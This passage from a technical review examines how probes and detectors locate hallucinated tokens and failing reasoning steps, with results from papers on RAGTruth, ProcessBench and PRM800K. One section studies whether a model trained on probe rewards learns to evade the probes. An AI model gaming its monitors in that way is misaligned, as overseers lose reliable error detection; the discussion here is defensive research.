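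Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but training on them was a poor substitute for training on long answers. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers had an AUC less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

Probes with adapters also worked on text by other models, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on their own model's text. This requires running the finished text through the probe's own model. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, similarly found that probes on the hidden states of smaller open models could judge the factuality of claims in other models' long answers. Their probes needed only one sampled answer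 and performed about as well as methods that need many, with up to 100 times less computation. However, a claim can take up a whole sentence, so a correct verdict on a claim doesn't identify the wrong word in it.

### Using probes to train the model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to find false statements by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and to train the model to correct them. The model answered the same kind of fact-heavy questions as in the previous study. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about five million checkable items in Gemma's answers, such as names, dates and specific claims. It looked each one up on the web twice and rejected 23% as unsupported. When the two verdicts differed, the researchers labeled the item as having insufficient information.

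Finding false items takes two probes. The localization probe finds the boundaries of each checkable item, true or false, by predicting whether each token belongs to the same item as the token before it. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", it should join "Mejia" to "Ramos" but not "Ramos" to "in". The classification probe then gives each item a single score for how likely it is to be false, so neither probe shows which word within an item is wrong.

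When Gemini supplied the boundaries, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94. When both probes ran on new text from the trained model, 88% of their flags were correct and they caught 61% of the false items. The scoring rules were somewhat lenient, since a flag of any length counted as correct if it contained a whole item that Gemini had marked false. Gemini also rechecked flags that overlapped with none of its marks and could still accept them.

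When the probes flag a statement, the model chooses whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades of such passages, score the result. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring passages more likely. At test time, the model can write 32 passages for each flag. The system takes the most common choice among them and uses the highest-scoring passage.

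The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. The average counts per answer show where it comes from:

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, minus the errors that the corrections resolve | 7.4 |

Training by itself accounts for 10 percentage points of the 58% reduction in hallucinations. Another 35 points come from the model making fewer false statements in the rest of an answer once a correction appears in it. Only 13 points come from resolving the flagged errors. With the same probes and its own untrained corrections inserted, the original model already achieved a reduction of about 31%. Crediting the full 58% to training on probe scores would therefore be misleading.

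The trained model also changed true statements too readily when the probes wrongly flagged them. It kept almost none of these statements, while the original model kept a little over a third. The 58% figure counts each such change as a new error.

### Do the probes stay valid after training?

Training a model against a probe could teach it to evade the probe instead of making fewer mistakes. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could then influence its reward only through the text it wrote, not by changing its own hidden states. It could still have found wording that the probes scored too favorably.

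Two pieces of evidence suggest that this didn't happen to any great extent. First, Gemini's grades improved with training. With one attempt per flag, it graded about 17% of the original model's responses to correct flags as successful, compared with about 52% of the trained model's. Second, the reward probes worked almost as well on the trained model's own hidden states as on the frozen copy's. Using the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts gave a success rate of 55.3% with the trained model's states and 55.5% with the frozen copy's.

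The probes that find the errors matter more for localization. They caught 62% of false items before training. After training, they caught 61% when the researchers inserted no corrections and 56% with corrections inserted. The drop to 56% could mean that the probes had become slightly less accurate on the trained model, or that the remaining errors were harder to catch. Training never rewarded the model for evading these two probes, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen if it did.

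These results cover 360 training steps on one model. Prasad and colleagues say that further training might lead the model to evade the probes. Gemini also labeled the training data, graded the corrections and counted the remaining errors, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would not show up in the results. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand but do not report a rate of agreement.

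### Detectors that only read the text

All the probes above use a model's internal numbers, but TokenHD, from Min and colleagues, doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to score each token in a solution to a mathematics problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and other models marked the errors. The F1 scores below cover only solutions with a marked error, and a separate column shows the share of tokens in correct solutions that each model left unflagged. This measures localization separately from false alarms, whereas the F1 in the first study combined them.

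| Model | F1, MATH-500 | F1, olympiad problems | Correct tokens unflagged, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 0.10 | 0.08 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD, 0.6B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD, 8B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 98.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 0.55 | 0.53 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini, prompted | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99.9% |

The smallest detector beats QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, at locating the marked tokens. Making the detector larger mainly reduces false alarms on MATH-500. The 8B version also outperforms three of the four models that labeled its training data. This is plausible because Min and colleagues weighted the four models' marks to match reference labels from stronger models, so the combined training labels were probably closer to the test labels than most of the individual models' labels were.

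These numbers can't be compared with the probes' AUCs because the texts, errors and measures all differ. But they show that a detector can match machine-made marks fairly well without using the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. The fine-tuned models on RAGTruth did the same with human marks. RAGTruth would suit a direct comparison of probes and detectors. Llama 2 and Mistral wrote some of its outputs, and their weights are public, so researchers could use the same human labels to train a probe on the writing model's hidden states and a detector like TokenHD.

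## Why does the model's signal fall at a different place from the human mark?

A method can respond to an error and still give its highest score to a word that nobody marked. Suppose a model writes "The tower was designed by Spanish architect Antoni Gaudi." about the Eiffel Tower, and an annotator marks "Spanish architect Antoni Gaudi". The method might respond in any of four places:

- at "by", because the model is already likely to name the wrong person
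- at "Spanish", the onset token (the first token of the marked span)
- at "Gaudi", the word that says who supposedly designed the tower
- at the full stop, when the model can process the finished claim

Common measures treat these cases very differently. In the table, each word counts as one token, as does the full stop. The method is assumed to give one token a high score and the other nine the same low score.

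| Token with the high score | AUC over tokens | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "by" | 0.42 | 0 |
| "Spanish" | 0.63 | 1 |
| "Gaudi" | 0.63 | 1 |
| the full stop | 0.42 | 0 |

Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, so a method that always responded at "by" or at the full stop would look worse than chance at localization.

### Before the marked words

A signal can come before the error because the question may be one the model often gets wrong. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding, that hidden states at the prompt carry information about the whole future response, including its factual consistency.

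But such a signal can't tell us which answer the model will give if the software picks tokens at random. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) therefore defines the target as the risk of the prompt:

risk = sum over all possible answers of P(answer given the prompt) × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right)

If a model names the wrong designer in 30% of runs, the risk is 0.3 in every run, including those where it names the right one. Human marks cover only the text that the model wrote. A perfect risk signal would therefore be as high before some correct answers as before wrong ones, and a test against human marks would count those high values as false alarms.

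In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) separated the risk of an error from the outcome by having a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complete each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. Right and wrong runs of the same prompt have identical hidden states before the first new token because the input is the same. In 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed, the model's predictions in the two groups diverged immediately after that token.

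The shared state still predicted how often each prompt led to a wrong answer, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of this correlation may reflect the type of prompt, since error rates differ a lot between types. Some prompts contain a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," while others ask about scientific effects that don't exist.

Akarlar also tested whether the first step commits the model to an error. Copying a hidden state from a wrong run into a right one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. Copying from a right run into a wrong one corrected the answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that the model falls into errors more easily than it recovers from them. But when the model answered these prompts again without any copying, it was right only 10.4% of the time, so wrong answers may have been the usual outcome. To interpret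 the 87.5%, we would need to know how often copying an irrelevant state also makes a right answer wrong.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes before and during the answer, using 500 trivia questions and seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. For Pythia-1.4B, the AUC fell from 0.663 before the answer to 0.580 at the answer's fourth token (p = 0.012). For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.630 to 0.601 (p = 0.038). The paper reports that the first drop survives a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, but with seven tests the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.007 to survive. I take this as decent evidence that a weak signal exists before the answer, but not that it is strongest there.

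A signal may appear just one token early. The model computes the probabilities for "Spanish" from the hidden state at "by". Researchers usually record the model's uncertainty at "Spanish", inside the mark, but a probe that detected the same uncertainty in the hidden states would respond at "by", outside the mark.

### At the first marked token

A model writes from left to right, so each token of a false phrase makes the rest of the phrase more likely. The probabilities for our sentence might look like this:

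| Token | Probability given all earlier tokens | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| architect | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Antoni | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Gaudi | 0.99 | 0.01 |

After "Spanish architect Antoni", nearly any model would continue with "Gaudi", whether or not the sentence is true. A method that measures uncertainty will therefore respond to "Spanish" but not to "architect", "Antoni" or "Gaudi", which the annotator also marked.

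Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found this pattern in RAGTruth's human marks. They used texts by four models (Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) with about 6,900 marked spans. For each token, they computed several measures from the output of the model that wrote it. These included entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible, and perplexity, which is high when the model writes an improbable token. They then measured how well each one separated marked tokens from unmarked ones, and how this varied with the marked token's position in its span.

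For the first marked token, entropy and perplexity had an AUC close to 0.8 with all four models. For later tokens, every measure had an AUC barely above 0.5. These measures capture only output uncertainty, so the hidden states may still contain signs of the error after the first token.

A strong signal at the first token can almost disappear from an overall score. If every span has eight tokens, with an AUC of 0.80 for the first and 0.52 for each of the others, the AUC for all marked tokens is

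(0.80 + 7 × 0.52) / 8 = 0.56

Uncertainty is a fairly good sign of where errors start, but we might then conclude that it is almost unrelated to them.

The AUC for first tokens also varied a lot between individual responses. Some of this variation is probably noise, since a response with errors had on average only about two marked spans, and so about two first tokens to test. But the variation means we can't rely on an entropy peak to find the error in a given response.

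A bigger concern is that correct phrases also start at points where many continuations are possible. In "finished in 1889", the model may be uncertain just before it writes the correct year. Snel and Oh compared the marked tokens with unmarked ones at various positions in a response, but not specifically with the first tokens of correct names and dates, so some of the 0.8 could come from detecting where an informative phrase begins.

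There is some evidence of the same pattern in hidden states. *External Observers May See More Clearly* trained classifiers to sort tokens into three groups: the first token of an error, a later token of an error, and everything else. On text by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the simplest classifier gave these results:

| Measure | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.72 |
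| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| The same for random scores | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The classifier's F1 is lower for first tokens than for later ones, but first tokens are also much rarer. The area under the precision–recall curve is about 14 times the chance level for first tokens and less than twice the chance level for later ones. However, the test set has only 265 first tokens, and the classifier was trained to recognize them as a separate group, so it could have learned what the start of a phrase looks like.

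*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) lined up 1,136 RAGTruth spans at their first token. Average entropy rose from 1.18 just before the span to 1.66 at its start. The entropy was computed with TinyLlama, which wrote none of the texts, so the increase shows that the marked words were hard for another model to predict, not that the model that wrote them was uncertain.

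The average score of Itkin's trained detector instead rose gradually, from 0.45 before the span to 0.65 at position 20. The detector doesn't use the writing model's hidden states, so this rise doesn't mean that a sign of error builds up inside that model. The detector combines 33 measurements of the text, some averaged over as many as 20 words, and processes the text in both directions. Its score before the span can therefore already reflect the false words that follow. Only about 9% of the marked spans in RAGTruth are longer than 20 tokens, so the average at position 20 either comes from a few long spans or includes words after the end of the error.

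### At the word that carries the answer

Other researchers look for the signal at the exact answer tokens, the words that a correct answer depends on. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of South Carolina with "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education...", where the exact answer token is "Columbia". The paper cites earlier work in which probes detected wrong answers best at these tokens. The same idea led Obeso and colleagues to add a penalty that requires only one high score in each false span.

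This finding shows where to read a probe to detect whether an answer is wrong. It doesn't show that a probe would pick out "Columbia" if it scored every word, because the researchers had already chosen that word. It also doesn't conflict with the results on first tokens, because in a short answer the exact answer token is often also the first wrong token.

In our sentence, the model is uncertain at "Spanish" but almost certain about the next word at "Gaudi", which names the supposed designer. If a probe responds only at "Spanish", it may be measuring uncertainty. A probe that responds at "Gaudi" must be using something else, possibly information about whether the claim is true. Testing probes on many false phrases with a predictable ending would show which response is more common.

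The signal at the answer can also depend on words elsewhere. Luo and colleagues blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". This changed the probe's prediction for some answers but not for others. When they ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's score barely changed for the answers whose prediction had stayed the same. The two tests are not very independent, since both remove information from the question. But the results suggest that a high score at one word can come from a conflict with an earlier word or from something about the answer itself.

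### After the span

A model may also represent an error more clearly after it has written the whole phrase. At the full stop, it can attend to the complete claim.

Two studies from Google DeepMind found this kind of signal in short trivia answers by Gemma 3 27B. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) asked the model to state its confidence in an answer it had given, then added a vector associated with high or low confidence to one token's hidden state. The stated confidence changed when the vector was added at the answer's last token or at the line break right after it, but not when it was added at the answer's first token or at the token before the answer.

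They also copied the hidden state at the line break from one trial into another. A state from a low-confidence trial lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence trial more than a state from another high-confidence trial did. This makes it less likely that the line break carries only the content of the answer.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, then showed the model its own answers and asked whether they were correct. It accepted 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUC of 0.96. Predictions from the stated confidence and the answer's probability reached at most 0.72, and the probability alone was no better than chance. The line break comes before the request to check the answer, so this information was present before the model was asked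 to check.

The researchers explain the difference in location by distinguishing between producing an answer and evaluating it. In these experiments, the model always wrote the most probable token, so the probabilities it used to write the answer could not identify that answer as worse than the alternatives. An evaluation of the finished answer can disagree with those probabilities.

This is good evidence that some information about errors appears after the answer. However, the 0.96 is for predicting the model's own verdict, which was wrong for most of the errors, rather than what a person would mark. The answers were also only a few tokens long and always ended with a line break, so we don't know whether a comma or full stop plays the same role in the middle of a long biography.

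The best position for reading the model's signal may also depend on how the text ends. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reads its probe at the last token of the first sentence because models often state the answer there, while the end of the full output can contain repetition or unrelated text. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests the last token of the prompt to see whether the model may be about to make an error, and the last token of the answer to see whether the finished answer contains a sign of one. Neither position would normally fall inside a human mark in the middle of a sentence.

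### Is the method wrong, or does the label mark something else?

Suppose a method gives its highest score to the full stop of our sentence. It may be a bad method that responds to the ends of sentences, or it may respond to the error at the point where the model has processed the whole claim, while the annotator marked the words that make the claim false. A low localization score fits both explanations, so we need further tests.

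The simplest check is to look at the same position in correct sentences. If full stops score just as high there, the method isn't responding to the error.

If they score lower, we can shift the scores and compare them with the marks again. For example, moving every score one token to the left would place the peak on "Gaudi". If the signal is consistently one token late, this should improve the match on other texts too. We should choose the shift on one set of texts and test it on another, since trying many shifts will usually produce a better match by luck. We should also measure early signals from the start of the span and late ones from its end, because spans differ in length.

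Widening the target is riskier than shifting it. In our ten-token sentence, a random token falls inside the mark 40% of the time. If we also accept the token on each side of the mark, the chance rises to 60%, and all four patterns from the start of this section count as hits.

Scoring only the first token of each span tests whether the method can find where an error starts. In Itkin's version of the RAGTruth labels, 90% of words that follow a marked word are also marked, compared with 0.6% of words that follow an unmarked one. A detector can therefore do well on most marked words just by keeping its score high once it has found an error.

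Itkin tested three detectors on all tokens and on first tokens alone, allowing an error of three tokens:

| Detector | AUC, all tokens | F1, first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one word at a time | 0.730 | 0.155 |
| Network that uses nearby words | 0.813 | 0.208 |
| Network that uses the whole text | 0.840 | 0.196 |

The detector with the best overall AUC is not the best at finding where errors start, and none of the three does this well. But first-token scores depend heavily on where annotators begin their marks, and annotators often disagree about that. If one starts at "by" and another at "Antoni", the "correct" position moves by three tokens even though the text and the model are the same.

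I think the most informative test is to correct the marked words and run the model on the text again. For example, we could change the sentence to "The tower was designed by engineers at Gustave Eiffel's company." If the high score at the full stop was a response to the error, it should fall. We should also replace Gaudi with another wrong architect, which should leave the score high. If the score falls after both edits, the method may be responding to Gaudi's name or to the editing itself.

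We can't use this test to explain a high score at "by", because the hidden state there doesn't depend on later tokens and so stays the same after the correction. To test an early signal, we can instead have the model continue the text many times from that point, as Akarlar did with whole prompts. If the share of wrong continuations rises with the score at "by", the signal reflects the risk of an error.

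Corrected text creates another problem because the model didn't write it. The model may assign a lower probability to the true answer than to "Gaudi", so an uncertainty score could rise when we fix the sentence. Probes trained on a model's own errors can also behave differently on edited text, as they did on the news summaries that CH-Wang and colleagues tested.

Comparing two natural responses to the same question avoids the editing problem, as long as the same model wrote both. Itkin found that responses with errors had an average entropy 0.295 higher than responses without errors when the paired responses came from different models, but only 0.090 higher when they came from the same model. Much of the apparent signal therefore came from differences in how the models write.

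RAGTruth would suit the correction test because the source text usually contains the information needed to correct an error. If the scores after the marked spans fell when researchers corrected the errors but not when they replaced them with other errors, the low localization score would be partly due to where people place their marks. The method would still need a way to trace the signal from the full stop back to "Gaudi" before it could show a reader which words are wrong.

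## Can probes find the step where reasoning goes wrong?

Probes can often predict that a solution will end in a wrong answer, but so far they have been poor at finding the step where it goes wrong. Mathematics suits this test because models write solutions in steps, so annotators can label a whole step instead of deciding where a false phrase begins and ends. Researchers define the wrong step in two ways, which can pick out different steps in the same solution.

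### How people label steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Annotators labeled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The researchers preferred to show annotators wrong solutions that their best model for scoring solutions had rated highly, so the errors are probably harder to notice than usual.

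Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked for less. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked only the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions, or said that there was none. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model's solution begins like this, with steps numbered from 0:

- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
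- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The labeled error is step 2, which loses a minus sign because cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ. Step 3 is true in itself but continues from a false result. Whether such a step is correct is debatable, so Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), another benchmark of reasoning steps, also does not define whether logical steps after a wrong one are correct.

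Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three of the five experts gave the same answer. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 96% of the correct grade-school solutions but only 67% of the wrong ones. For the hardest competition problems, the figures were 80% and 48%. Experts also find it harder to agree on where an error is than on whether a solution is correct. The discarded solutions probably include many with no obvious first error, so the benchmark may be easier than the task in general.

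### The step after which the model almost never recovers

The other definition depends on whether the model can still reach the right answer. Researchers cut a solution off after a given step, let the model finish it several times, and count the correct answers. Each continuation is called a rollout.

rollout rate = rollouts with a correct final answer / all rollouts from that step

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use these rates to define a failing step in a solution with a wrong answer:

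best reachable rate at step t = the highest rollout rate at step t or any later step

failing step = the first step where the best reachable rate is 0.1 or less

With eight rollouts, a rate of 0.1 or less means that none succeeded. With 16, it allows one success.

A sign error can be the failing step and the first wrong step at once. In the cosine solution, the model might usually get the right answer, 152, from step 1 but almost never from step 2. The two definitions come apart if the model notices its slip and later makes another mistake. The rates in this example are invented, with eight rollouts per step:

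| Step | What the model does | Rollout rate | Best reachable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduces 568° to 208° | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Writes cos 208° = cos 28° | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Concludes that n = 28 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Notices that cos 208° is negative and restores the minus sign | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Calculates 180 − 28 as 142 | 0 | 0 |

An annotator looking for the earliest error would mark step 2, but the failing step is step 5. The rate of 0 at step 3 doesn't count, because this solution recovered at step 4. If the model had subtracted correctly, the solution would have no failing step, but step 2 would still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 52% of those to the hardest problems.

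A failing step can also be valid. For example, the model might choose a correct approach but be unable to complete it. Subhnil and colleagues limited each rollout to 4,096 tokens, so a step that starts a long calculation could appear to fail only because the rollouts ran out of tokens.

Researchers also use rollouts as a cheap source of labels for process reward models, which read a solution and score each step. *SCAN* (2025) counts a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeds, and notes that the label depends on a model that makes mistakes itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that rollouts give steps too high a score when the model goes back and corrects its work, as in our example.

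*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares reward models trained on different kinds of labels. Human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench and rollout labels the worst. When the models were used to choose the best of eight solutions, rollout labels gave the best results and human labels the worst. This makes sense if rollout labels mainly train a model to recognize solutions that tend to reach the right answer, while human labels train it to recognize wrong steps.

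### Three ways to fail

Subhnil and colleagues had two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, solve about 36,000 hard problems, usually four times each. They ran rollouts from about every second step of each wrong solution and sorted the solutions into three types:

| Type | Where the model could still succeed | Share at 4B | Share at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Nowhere, even before the first step | 56% | 53% |
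| Failing step | Up to some point partway through | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | At every point tested | 5% | 9% |

Most wrong solutions therefore have no failing step partway through for a probe to find, although an annotator could still mark the first false statement in them. When there is a failing step, the best reachable rate is usually already low just before it, so the step ends a decline rather than ruining a promising solution.

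### Good at detection, poor at localization

The researchers first trained a probe, a small Transformer that reads one hidden state per step, to predict whether the final answer was correct. Its AUC was 0.81 for both models. A text-only baseline reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model using eleven features of the writing, such as sentence length and how often the model checked or reversed its work. The probe's lead is statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for saying that a probe uses information in the hidden states.

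This probe barely responds to the failing step. At 8B, its predicted chance of a correct answer was 3.5 percentage points lower there than at the solution's other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. At 4B, the difference from steps in a similar position was too small to detect. At a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B probe also classified as correct 81% of the wrong solutions with a failing step, which had become hopeless, compared with 47% of the near misses, which the model could still have saved.

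A probe trained on rollout rates used hidden states from the same layers but reversed this order. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. But the result shows we can't treat either order as the model's own ranking of its failures.

Subhnil and colleagues then trained a probe specifically to find the failing step. This one sees the hidden states of the whole finished solution and gives each step a probability. They compared it with a rule that uses only the solution's length:

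predicted step = f × (number of steps − 1), rounded

The researchers chose f using other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a 21-step solution. This works fairly well because failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing step.

| Test | Probe | Length rule |
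|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained on failing steps | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, same design, tested on a second set of rollout labels | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B, trained on rollout rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The first probe did worse than the length rule in all ten training runs, and no other single probe beat the rule either. But the probes may still have learned something besides length. In the first test, one method had a hit where the other missed in about a third of cases, and these hits were split about evenly between the probe and the rule. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) and by 1.7 points in another (−0.7 to 4.0).

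The researchers mention two problems that could hide a better result. The first is that they mistakenly extracted hidden states from up to 512 tokens before the end of the intended step. Each step has at least 400 tokens, so the hidden states should come from at most about one step too early, which is within the two-step error that the scoring allows.

The second problem, which they consider more important, is noise in the labels. If a model would succeed from some step 20% of the time, eight independent rollouts from that step would all fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. For 84 of 815 solutions, two sets of rollouts led to different failure types. Nobody knows how high a perfect probe would score against such labels, so a better probe could still exist. The study also covers only one model family and mainly two layers.

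### A signal from the first step

A probe can predict a wrong answer long before the solution ends. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on solutions to 100 mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the first step predicted a wrong final answer with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 at the end of the full solution. This test had only 89 solutions, and the interval for the first-step AUC is 0.63 to 0.84. On a larger test of 200 problems, the full-solution probe reached 0.95, so the gap between the two probes may be larger than it was in the smaller test.

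The researchers also tracked the average score from step to step. In the 3B model, the gap between wrong and correct solutions was largest at step 1, at 0.41. They call this signal front-loaded. In the 7B model, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solution progressed.

Neither pattern locates an error. A signal that is strongest at step 1 in every wrong solution can't tell us that one solution fails at step 2 and another at step 7. The growing gap in the 7B model could come from a sudden jump at each solution's first wrong step or from a slow rise everywhere, and an average can't separate the two. To see why detection and localization come apart, we can split a probe's score into two parts:

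score of a step = part shared by the whole solution + part specific to the step

A hard problem raises the part of the probe's score that all steps in a solution share, because the model is more likely to get the problem wrong. This helps the probe separate wrong solutions from correct ones, but it can't change which step scores highest because it raises every step's score equally. A probe could detect wrong answers very well from the shared part alone.

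Differences between problems probably explain much of the 0.95. When Yuan and colleagues compared several solutions to the same problem, wrong solutions scored on average 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than correct ones in three models and 0.13 higher in a fourth. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these differences correspond to an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 in the three models and 0.54 in the fourth. These estimates are rough because there were only 13 to 24 suitable problems per model.

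The researchers say the signal appears before any error is visible in the text. A classifier that used only the words of the first step had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.787 for the probe. But the classifier works from weighted word counts, which are nearly the same for "cos 208° = cos 28°" and "cos 208° = −cos 28°". The hidden state can also reflect the problem statement, which the classifier didn't get. Nobody labeled the steps, so some first steps may already have contained the error. Zheng and colleagues found that many errors in solutions to similar problems occur within the first four steps.

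### Diagnostic, not causal

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to correct the model in four ways:

- They subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states while the model wrote. Removing it exactly once raised accuracy from 53% to 55% in the 3B model and from 60% to 61% in the 7B model. No strength gained more than 4 points, and the strongest cost the 3B model 6 points.
- They generated 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The 3B model got 62% right this way, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of problems.
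- They asked the model to try again. Always retrying lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only when the answer was actually wrong gained 1 point.
- They copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. This cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35% and left the 7B model's at 33%. An equal blend of the two states reduced accuracy to 0% and 7%.

They conclude that the signal the probe reads is diagnostic and not causal. It accompanies errors, but changing it doesn't remove them.

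The evidence supports the narrower claim that these methods don't turn the signal into a useful correction. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't test causation, and its poor result fits the weak separation between solutions to the same problem. The blended states made the text incoherent, which shows that the intervention broke the model, but that doesn't show the signal has no effect. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. This is not a clear failure, though the gain may be only two more correct answers, since the reported percentages fit a test of 15 attempts.

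In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, which imitate those parts using a small number of active features that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced each step and trained a classifier on the structure of the resulting graph. They also corrected some of the model's faulty reasoning by changing individual features. These experiments were exploratory, but they suggest that a specific feature can be a better target for correction than a direction that predicts failure in general.

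Their classifier also found wrong steps better than a linear probe did, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.56 on grade-school problems and 0.92 against 0.54 on synthetic arithmetic. A program checked the synthetic arithmetic steps. A larger language model labeled the grade-school steps, and people reviewed a substantial part of them.

### Results on human step labels

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) ran the most direct test of hidden states against human step labels. They averaged the hidden states within each step and trained a linear probe and a larger network, the "student", which reads the whole solution in both directions. A third system, the "teacher", uses the correct labels even during the test. The predicted first error is the first step whose score crosses a threshold.

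| Method | ProcessBench: AUC for steps | ProcessBench: first error found | PRM800K: AUC for steps | PRM800K: first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% | 0.91 | 68.8% |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% | 1.00 | 92.9% |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.57 | 46.3% | 0.55 | 43.8% |
| Teacher (sees the labels) | 0.91 | 68.7% | 0.99 | 88.4% |

On ProcessBench, both probes separate wrong steps from correct ones better than entropy does, but entropy finds the first error more often. One reason may be that Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong. Within a single solution, all the wrong steps then come after all the correct ones, so a score equal to the step number would have a perfect AUC. A probe can therefore raise its AUC just by giving later steps higher scores.

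The student's 34.4% accuracy may be no better than that of a method that never flags an error. About 35% of the solutions in ProcessBench have no error, so such a method would score about the same if the accuracy figure includes them.

The high PRM800K scores could also simply reflect where the solutions end. Zheng and colleagues note that solutions in the second phase of PRM800K's test set stop at the first wrong step. If Alvarez and Baheri used such solutions, the student could score well by choosing the last step of any unfinished solution. When they trained it only on the other datasets, it found the first error in just 9.7% of PRM800K solutions.

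Alvarez and Baheri treat the teacher as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states, but the teacher's score partly comes from the labels. The teacher measures each step's distance from the average of that solution's correct steps, and when the step is correct, that average includes the step itself. Even if the hidden states were pure noise, in a solution with two correct steps the expected squared distance from the average would be three times as large for a wrong step as for a correct one.

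These tests also mostly use hidden states from a model reading another model's solution. PRM800K's solutions came from a version of GPT-4, while the probes use hidden states from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. ProcessBench would allow a better test because it records which model wrote each solution. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 526 of them, and its weights are public, so researchers could use the same human labels to compare its hidden states on those solutions with another model's.

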